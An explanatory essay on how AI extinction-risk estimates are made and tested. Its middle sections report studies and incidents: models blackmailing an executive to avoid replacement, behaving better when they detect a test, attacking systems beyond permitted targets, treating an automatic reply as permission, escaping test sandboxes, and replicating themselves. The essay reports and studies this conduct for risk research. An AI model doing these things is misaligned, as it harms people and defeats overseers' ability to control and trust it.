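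Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these problems and the small samples. They chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance", and over 25 years 12% of the nuclear events and 23% of the border changes happened. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within a century, and nobody can finish scoring those estimates until 2097.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

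The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. This method avoids the wait for outcomes by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested in *Reciprocal Scoring* whether it makes people forecast as carefully as rewarding them for being right does.

In one study, researchers asked 1,284 people ten questions about June 30, 2021, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new Covid-19 cases in India. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes by trying to match the outcomes. Another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

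On the main measure, people rewarded for matching the panel were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching reality, and both groups beat the control group. On a second measure, which covered the full range of outcomes each person considered plausible, those rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the other rewarded group but still better than the control group.

In a second study, two separate teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. But they greatly underestimated total deaths. In August 2020, the median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and by late September 2021 the actual number was already 317,000.

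Karger and colleagues use an example to explain when the method should work. Anna, Bob and Charlie each predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. In each case, none of them could gain by changing their answer alone, so any of the three outcomes could persist.

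Careful work is the best way to score well if everyone knows that at least one person will do it regardless, and if everyone expects it to lead to the same answer. The second condition is reasonable for the price of oil, since anyone who looks it up will find the same recent prices. It is doubtful for extinction by AI, because the tournament's participants spent months on the question and still disagreed. A participant who wanted to score well therefore had good reason to study the other participants instead of AI.

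If future participants start from the tournament's published medians, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, each will get a good score by staying close to them, whether the true risk is 0.01% or 30%.

The method can also discourage people from using what they know. If a participant finds strong evidence of danger and expects the other team to miss it, honestly reporting a higher estimate would lower the participant's expected score. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But a participant who expects the other team to see the evidence and dismiss it still has a reason to report the lower number.

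It is hard to say how often people would give in to this temptation. In an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 study, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference at about 15%. A 15% difference would hardly matter when estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but these forecasters had recent data on deaths and infections, which kept their answers close together.

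In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for research on threats to humanity. They argue that it could save an enormous number of lives in expectation even if it improved forecasts only modestly, and only for one to five years ahead.

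## Which steps towards extinction can be tested, and what have the tests found?

Researchers can't run an experiment on extinction, but they can divide the path to it into steps and test some of them. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the best-known list of steps. Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that can make plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at work that brings real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He argued that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 if six claims are all true, and he estimated the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones are true.

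Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the argument and give their own estimates. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the same six claims. The last column covers the ten reviewers who gave clear answers for most steps.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Reviewers (lowest and highest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 80% | 10% to 90% |
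| 2. They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% | 20% to 90% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek unintended power are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10% to 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% to 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% to 98% |
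| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% to 65% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. About a year later, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for each step, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%.

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate, assigning only 0.1% to step 3 and 0.5% to step 5. The other nine reviewers' overall estimates still ranged from 0.4% to 65%, a factor of about 160. No two of them differed by more than a factor of ten on any single step, but they had moderate disagreements throughout the chain.

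The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith most about the last three steps, for which their probabilities multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. They were more pessimistic than he was about the first three, for which their probabilities multiply to 42% and his to 21%. They expected powerful AI that is hard to align, but they also expected people to stop its failures from growing into a permanent loss of power.

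### Does the chain itself distort the estimate?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls Carlsmith's estimate of 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares thinks many separate things have to go well for humanity to survive, so Carlsmith should multiply the probabilities along the path to survival rather than the path to catastrophe.

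A long chain of steps can also mislead forecasters. To answer step 5, they have to imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and nobody has fixed the underlying problem. People in that world respond badly to danger, which should raise the probability of losing control altogether. Forecasters who answer with today's world in mind will get a product that is too low.

The answers show some sign of this bias. The superforecasters' medians for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. That fivefold gap needn't all be bias, because the product of several medians can differ from the median of the products. Daniel Kokotajlo's numbers multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Carlsmith tried a shorter version with three steps and again got about 5%, though he doubted that this protected him much from the bias, since he was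 already used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that people who refuse to split the argument can forget how many things have to be true at once.

Carlsmith's estimate excludes disasters in which humans misuse power that AI gives them, and those in which AI goes wrong without seeking power. None of his six steps requires people to die, so an estimate of extinction needs a further step. Someone who accepts his 5% and thinks permanent disempowerment would have a one in five chance of ending in everyone's death would estimate the risk of extinction by this route at 1%.

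### How capable are the systems?

The most widely used measure of general capability is METR's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks, mostly in software, that skilled humans have also done. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon of the best models has recently doubled about every four months.

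The tasks have become too easy to measure the best models well. METR (2026) said in January that its suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. By May it could say only that one Anthropic model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats any higher figure as unreliable.

Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a human 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. People who extrapolate the curve usually assume that each doubling is the same gain.

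In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some kinds of task but were weaker where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who with Arvind Narayanan disputes the basis for extinction estimates, said he wasn't surprised.

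Records from real work also look less impressive than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). They still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, although METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for another company's model. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, infers that benchmarks select for tidy tasks with clear answers, and that forecasts built on them greatly exaggerate what AI can do. But OpenAI's figures also roughly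 doubled in seven months, so the dispute is about both how much real work agents can do now and how fast that is growing.

The most consequential measurement is of AI's effect on AI research. From August to October 2026, METR had access to internal data and staff at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. It also warned that its index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

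Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to decide how much to trust METR. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

In one field, hacking, the most capable AI models are now too good for the tests to measure their limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's protected research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's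 median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI considered these results a minimum, since better tools, larger budgets or human help could improve them. But the test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

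Even spectacular results of this kind matter less than one might expect for most of the disagreement about extinction. The superforecasters had already given step 1 a probability of 80%, so if they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their overall estimate would rise only from 1% to 1.25%. The results should matter more to someone like the philosopher David Wallace, who gave step 1 only 10% and whose estimate could rise tenfold if he became certain of it. A concerned reader can reply that the steps are connected, because systems that arrive sooner and improve faster leave people less time to make them safe.

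### Can an AI system copy itself and stay running?

An AI system would be much harder to stop if it could copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, pay for them and avoid shutdown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the skeptics and the concerned hoped to make progress on questions central to their disagreement, including whether METR or a similar group would find evidence of autonomous replication by 2030.

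AISI has tested the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides replication into obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's own files out of a secured system, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running. Black and colleagues tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and above 50% on the hardest versions of 9. Models could rent computers and copy files out of systems with simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would last. The study concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

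Their score is generous because a model passes a task if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model with a 50% chance of passing this way has about a 7% chance of succeeding on each attempt. That may be enough for a program that can retry unnoticed, but far too little for one that is caught the first time it fails.

Models have since improved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put the best models' success rate on its replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. In 2026, Zero Energy showed that newer models can break into well-secured systems, and in several incidents agents left the environments meant to contain them.

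These results partly answer the question about autonomous replication and make a positive finding before 2030 look more likely than it did in 2023, but they don't amount to a positive finding. An agent that breaks into a network during a test still runs on its developer's computers, at its developer's expense, and stops when the developer stops it. None of the AISI or METR results described here show an AI system supporting itself for weeks while people try to shut it down. A skeptic who wanted to see the whole sequence can reasonably keep waiting, while someone already concerned will notice that the missing parts are mostly persistence and money, and that scores on the other parts rose twelvefold in two years.

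### Do AI systems act against people's intentions?

Carlsmith's third and fourth steps are about what AI systems try to do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compared Carlsmith's claims with the available evidence, which it found concerning but inconclusive. AI systems often exploited loopholes in the goals people gave them, but there was no public example of one seeking power against its developers' wishes.

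Researchers have since produced something close to that in artificial settings. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published by Anthropic, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the result shows that a model can do this but is almost no evidence of how often one would outside the experiment.

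A second result from the same study is harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was in a test. This kind of behavior is why the concerned person in the earlier example found a flawless safety score alarming.

Models are also fairly good at telling when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, the best model scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that covert misbehavior by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs after it was trained not to deceive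 users or secretly break rules. But the paper also found that models misbehave less when their written reasoning mentions that they may be in a test, so part of the drop may come from better recognition of tests.

In September 2026, AISI reported a test of whether models exceed the limits of a task when tempted to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulated security exercise in which AISI counted how often a model attacked software outside the permitted targets. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra still did it occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer. It often asked permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that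 the reply was probably automatic.

AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such behavior, and it says the main limitation is that the model may have recognized the simulation. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might attack more freely because no one can get hurt, or more cautiously because it is being watched. The blackmail study suggests it would be more cautious, but that study involved a different model and a different temptation.

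The incidents of 2026 remove some of this doubt, because the agents reached real systems. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organizations' systems during tests, after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal and read files that were not public. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents took 19 unsanctioned actions involving real outside systems during AISI's own tests.

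A skeptic can point out that most of these agents had been told to hack something, often with weakened safeguards, and went too far. They don't appear to have wanted power for purposes of their own. On this view, the agents failed to follow limits, a problem companies have strong commercial reasons to fix. A concerned reader will answer that instrumental convergence predicts this behavior: an agent gains unauthorized access because it helps with an assigned goal, without any wish to rule humans.

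Both sides can explain the incidents, so they are weak evidence for either side. Suppose the incidents were 90% likely if AI will eventually cause extinction and 60% likely if it won't. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a 0.1% estimate of the probability of extinction to 0.15% and a 25% estimate to 33%.

### Do people notice failures and correct them?

The superforecasters disagreed most with Carlsmith about whether failures would grow out of control, so evidence about how well society corrects failures could in principle narrow the disagreement more than evidence about AI capability. Unlike capability, which a benchmark can measure in an afternoon, society's response can be tested only when a failure happens, so evidence about it is harder to collect.

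The 2026 incidents give a few examples. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest security tests after its own agents took "sustained action against real people" in a small number of runs. The institute limited agents' internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how the tests were designed. By October 1 it had resumed most of the paused tests. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that it grew faster after the Hugging Face incident.

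People with a low estimate think dangerous technologies usually cause small accidents early, and that people learn of these and take precautions in time to prevent a disaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, thought correction would be relatively easy unless AI improved explosively or many systems jointly deceived people for a long time.

Soares expects warnings to help far less. He thinks only a narrow range of AI systems could do enormous damage and still be weak enough for people to stop, so humanity might never get a warning on that scale, and would probably respond badly if it did. Nothing in 2026 came near Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars of damage, so the year's events tested how people respond to small failures but did not test Soares's claim.

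The record also favors optimism because it includes only the failures people have discovered. They can't correct the others, and nobody knows how many there are. AISI says that studying past incidents helps to find similar failures, but that finding new kinds remains "an urgent and open technical question". It adds that containment and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

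Zero Energy had no defenders, human or AI. According to Help Net Security, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team. The test measured attack but not correction, the part the two sides disagree about most.

### Could AI physically kill everyone?

Even if an AI system escaped human control, killing every human would be difficult. In 2025 RAND, an American research organization, published a study of whether AI could do it, leaving aside whether it would have that goal. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of three began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove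 it.

- **Nuclear war:** The team concluded that even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.
- **Disease:** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team nevertheless judged extinction plausible here, if AI could combine several engineered pathogens and also reach the communities that would isolate themselves.
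- **Climate:** Carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. AI would have to arrange this production without anyone stopping it.

The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons and failed for the other two. The Sociable quotes the study's conclusion that extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and that even such an actor would face major constraints. Vermeer lists four things an AI system would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after human society collapsed.

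RAND's analysis is theoretical, based on known physical limits, and it partly supports both sides. It supports skeptics by showing that the last step is hard and that most imaginable disasters, including terrible ones, would leave survivors. That is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe. People who are more worried can point out that skeptical researchers set out to show that AI couldn't cause extinction and found two ways it might. The researchers examined only threats that humans already understand. An AI system much better than humans at science might find others, and one that had permanently taken control could take decades to kill everyone. It might also cause extinction without aiming to, if it took the land and energy that people need to live and nobody could stop it. RAND's conclusion about intent covers only its three scenarios, so it does not rule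 this out.

### Has this evidence changed anyone's estimate?

METR's findings at Anthropic did change some people's minds, mostly about speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the most careful account. Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI progress could feed on itself, divides that feedback into three stages:

1. Better AI does more research work.
2. More research work adds to the total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power holds it back.
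3. More effort produces better AI.

He found the first stage much stronger than he had thought. He changed his view of the second only a little, because computing power might still become the limit, though a doubling of speed without reaching that limit already rules out the strongest versions of the claim that computing power must become one. He also became somewhat more confident in the third. Overall, he moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research sooner, and moderately towards expecting an explosion of progress afterwards. He gives no estimate of the likelihood of extinction, either before or after these changes in his views.

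Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report moved many people towards shorter timelines, but that he changed his own only slightly because he had expected roughly this result. He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. According to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, said after the report that he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Lifland had put the risk at 30% when he reviewed Carlsmith's argument, and he didn't give an updated estimate.

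All these people were already interested in fast progress or worried about it. None of their statements documents a change in an extinction estimate, and none comes from a skeptic who has become concerned. Some skeptics may have become concerned without publishing anything. But we would expect this pattern if the new evidence mostly concerns Carlsmith's first step, which many skeptics had already accepted.

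### Steps that no current test can reach

Step 3 is about systems that could overpower humanity if they tried, and no such system is known to exist. Researchers can study how today's models behave and how training changes them. To apply the results to much more capable systems, they have to assume either that the same methods will keep working or that they won't, and they can't test that assumption on today's models.

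Testing such a system directly could miss the danger, because a safe test has to take place while people can still shut the system down. A system with unwanted goals has little reason to act on them then, but a good reason once people can't shut it down. Researchers can build a simulation in which a takeover seems possible, but current models already suspect simulations, and a system able to outwit humanity would probably be better at recognizing them.

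Whether failures would spread from one company or country to all of humanity is also untested. The superforecasters gave this a 5% chance and Carlsmith 40%. The outcome depends on how many powerful systems exist, whether they would help or oppose one another, and how governments would behave in an emergency that none has faced. Vermeer's last requirement, that AI keep going without people, involves power stations, chip factories and repairs as well as software. RepliBench tests whether a model can keep itself running on rented computers, which humans maintain.

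Step 6 is more a value judgment than a prediction. The superforecasters put the probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 40%, and Carlsmith put it at 95%. Much of that difference is about what makes a future good, so it could remain even if they agreed on every fact.

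## What research would bring the estimates closer to the truth?

The physicist Richard Feynman found that before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He reported this in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident. That thousandfold gap is wider than the one between the median skeptic and the median concerned participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. Later flights showed that the engineers were far closer to the truth. Estimates for reactor meltdowns and asteroid impacts have also narrowed, for different reasons.

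### How other fields narrowed their estimates

NASA flew the Shuttle safely 24 times before it lost *Challenger*. Those flights did little to show which of the two estimates was right, because 24 safe flights were nearly certain if the managers were right and still 79% likely if the engineers were. The loss on the 25th flight was a thousand times as probable on the engineers' estimate as on the managers'. By 2004, according to *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk*, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, and it flew 22 more without another loss. Two losses in 135 flights is 1 in 68, but with so few losses, the true average could plausibly have been from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 550, though not the managers' 1 in 100,000.

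People could have rejected the managers' figure before any Shuttle was lost. Feynman's report describes how a safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25. The report gives 1 in 50 as a reasonable figure if the early flights of new designs are left out. There were also warning signs from the Shuttle's own flights, where hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case to a depth of a third of their radius. Officials found this reassuring. A seal in an experiment had failed only when cut to its full radius, so they concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong.

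The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. NASA's Teri Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flight experience to reconstruct the risk at important points in the program. She found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after NASA had learned what caused the two shuttle losses. She put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12, according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. If the risk stayed near 1 in 12, NASA had about a 12% chance of completing 24 flights safely, so either it was lucky or the reconstruction somewhat overstates the risk.

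Reactor accidents are a closer comparison to AI, because experts had to estimate their probability before any large commercial reactor had melted down. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how widely the early estimates varied. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts to put the chance of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. In the 1960s, a contractor with very little operating data could say only that the chance was no higher than one in 500. Another attempt gave figures between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion.

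In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to do better. His team used fault trees, which start from a disaster and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, a reactor core might melt if it loses its cooling water and the emergency pumps fail, and the pumps might fail because a valve sticks or the power goes out. Engineers had records of how often valves stick and power goes out, so the team could calculate how often the whole combination should occur. The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

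Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), who reviewed the study for the US government in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, were less confident. They called the method sound but could not tell whether the result was too high or too low, and thought its error bounds were "greatly understated". The nuclear industry disputed some of this. Science Applications, Inc., in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at most about 4 times too low. *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, cites an industry report that described the error bounds as only "perhaps understated".

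Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melting (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives 1 in 3,000. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 4%. The comparison is imperfect because the study was about American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. Still, the study seems to have been too optimistic by less than a factor of ten. Earlier estimates had differed by a factor of 20 trillion, and using component data produced one that was roughly right.

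Astronomers reduced uncertainty about asteroids in a third way, by finding nearly all the large ones. They have located more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide, and none of those is on course to hit Earth this century. If they have found 95% and ruled out a collision with each, the remaining risk is about a twentieth of what it would be if they had found none. This works because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead.

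AI researchers can supply only some of these kinds of evidence. They can test particular skills or safeguards thousands of times, but extinction can't be repeated. They have plenty of near misses to study, including the incidents of 2026. Component data is harder to get. Feynman criticized NASA for designing the Shuttle's main engine all at once, without first studying its materials and parts in detail, because this made faults expensive to find and fix. Large AI models are an extreme case, since developers train each one as a whole and often replace it within months. Researchers could count all of the largest data centers, but nobody can predict what the systems inside them will do the way astronomers predict an orbit.

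*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs from *Challenger* only in degree, because NASA's engineers had no large statistical trials either and had to use expert judgment. That is true of the Shuttle as a whole, but the engineers could also consult the record of nearly 2,900 rocket flights and about 250,000 seconds of running the Shuttle's engines. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems that could overpower humanity.

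### How accurately must each step be known?

Suppose an estimate of extinction risk is the product of six probabilities, as in Carlsmith's argument. To stay within a range whose top is ten times its bottom, the product can be too high or too low by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2.

Errors in a product multiply. If every step is too high by a factor f, the result is too high by f⁶. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they partly cancel. The logarithms of the errors then add like steps in a random walk, so the typical error in the product is f to the power √6, or about 2.45. Setting each expression equal to √10 gives the accuracy required:

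| How the errors behave | Calculation | Largest typical error per step | Range for a step estimated at 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | f^2.45 = 3.16 | 1.6 | 25% to 64% |
| All in the same direction | f⁶ = 3.16 | 1.2 | 33% to 48% |

"Typical" here means one standard deviation, so about a third of estimates would still miss by more. For estimates to stay inside the tenfold range 95% of the time, each step would have to be accurate to within a factor of about 1.3 if the errors are independent, or about 1.1 if they move together.

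The first of these standards seems achievable for some steps, but the second is very hard to meet. Errors are probably correlated to some extent. For example, someone who overestimates how well people respond to danger will underestimate both the chance that AI does serious damage and the chance that the damage spreads.

Research doesn't have to improve every step equally, though. The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 25 times the product of the superforecasters' medians. If Carlsmith and the superforecasters agreed on how likely AI failures are to grow until nearly all humans permanently lose power, and nothing else changed, the products would differ by a factor of only three.

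### Does uncertainty about the steps make the risk lower?

Bates, a health economist, argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that people who multiply their best guesses for each step overlook how uncertainty about the steps affects the result. For example, if two steps must both happen and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely, the best guess for each is 50% and the product of the best guesses is 25%. But the four equally likely combinations give true products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so there is a three-in-four chance that the risk is 9% or lower.

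High and low values don't cancel out, because a single low step keeps the product low. With six such steps, the product of the best guesses is 1.6%, but a typical combination, with three high steps and three low ones, gives only 0.07%.

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's and assuming that someone had built AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then picked one person's answer to each step at random, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponded to a risk of 1.6%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that there is a small chance it is very high.

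Critics objected that a decision-maker has to take a small chance of a very high risk into account. In the two-step example, the average of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81% is still 25%, and anyone betting on the outcome should use that figure. The ordinary average of Bates's simulated results was 9.6%, six times the headline number.

A second objection is that randomly mixing experts' answers can make the risk look too low. One reader imagined two experts, one who gives 10% for each of the six steps and one who gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, so someone who thinks they are equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 47%. Choosing each step's answer at random from either expert gives an average of only 2.6%, because almost every combination includes at least one of the 10% answers. If experts disagree because they have different views of the whole problem, most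 of those combinations represent views that neither expert holds.

Bates accepted that this was the strongest objection, but found only modest correlations between most of the survey answers. Keeping each person's six answers together raised the ordinary average to 17.3% and the geometric average to 2.3%. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step raised the geometric average more, to about 7%. Critics also pointed out that a single chain of steps leaves out other routes to disaster, and that including them would raise the total.

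So Bates's argument helps explain why people with similar doubts can report very different numbers, but it doesn't show that AI is safer than people think. It also suggests where to do research. Bates found that one of the most informative questions was whether an AI system that had gained access to powerful resources could then disempower humanity. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts also differed most from the full group on this question, at 76% against 57%.

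### How low can a credible estimate be?

In the late 1960s, nuclear engineers disagreed about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. General Electric, which sold reactors, put the chance of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and that Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, accused the company of using "fake probabilities". General Electric's figure could be right only if common-cause failures, in which one defect disables every backup at once, were virtually impossible. Such a defect had already disabled shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

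Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for allowing for a mistaken argument, which matters most when an estimate is very low. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "assuming". Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader finds its argument very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and puts the risk of the disaster at 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

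One in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Ord and colleagues recommend separately judging whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Someone who is 98% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculations should give the argument about an 8% chance of being flawed.

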